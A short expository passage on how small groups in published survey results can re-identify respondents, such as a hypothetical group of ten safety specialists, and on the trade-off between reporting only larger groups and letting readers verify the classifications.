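Leaving out names may not keep people anonymous when the groups are small. If a study reported that nine of ten highly published safety specialists were convinced, colleagues would try to work out who the tenth was. Publishing percentages only for groups of, say, 50 or more would protect that person, and independent researchers could check the full data under a confidentiality agreement. But other readers could no longer verify the classifications themselves.
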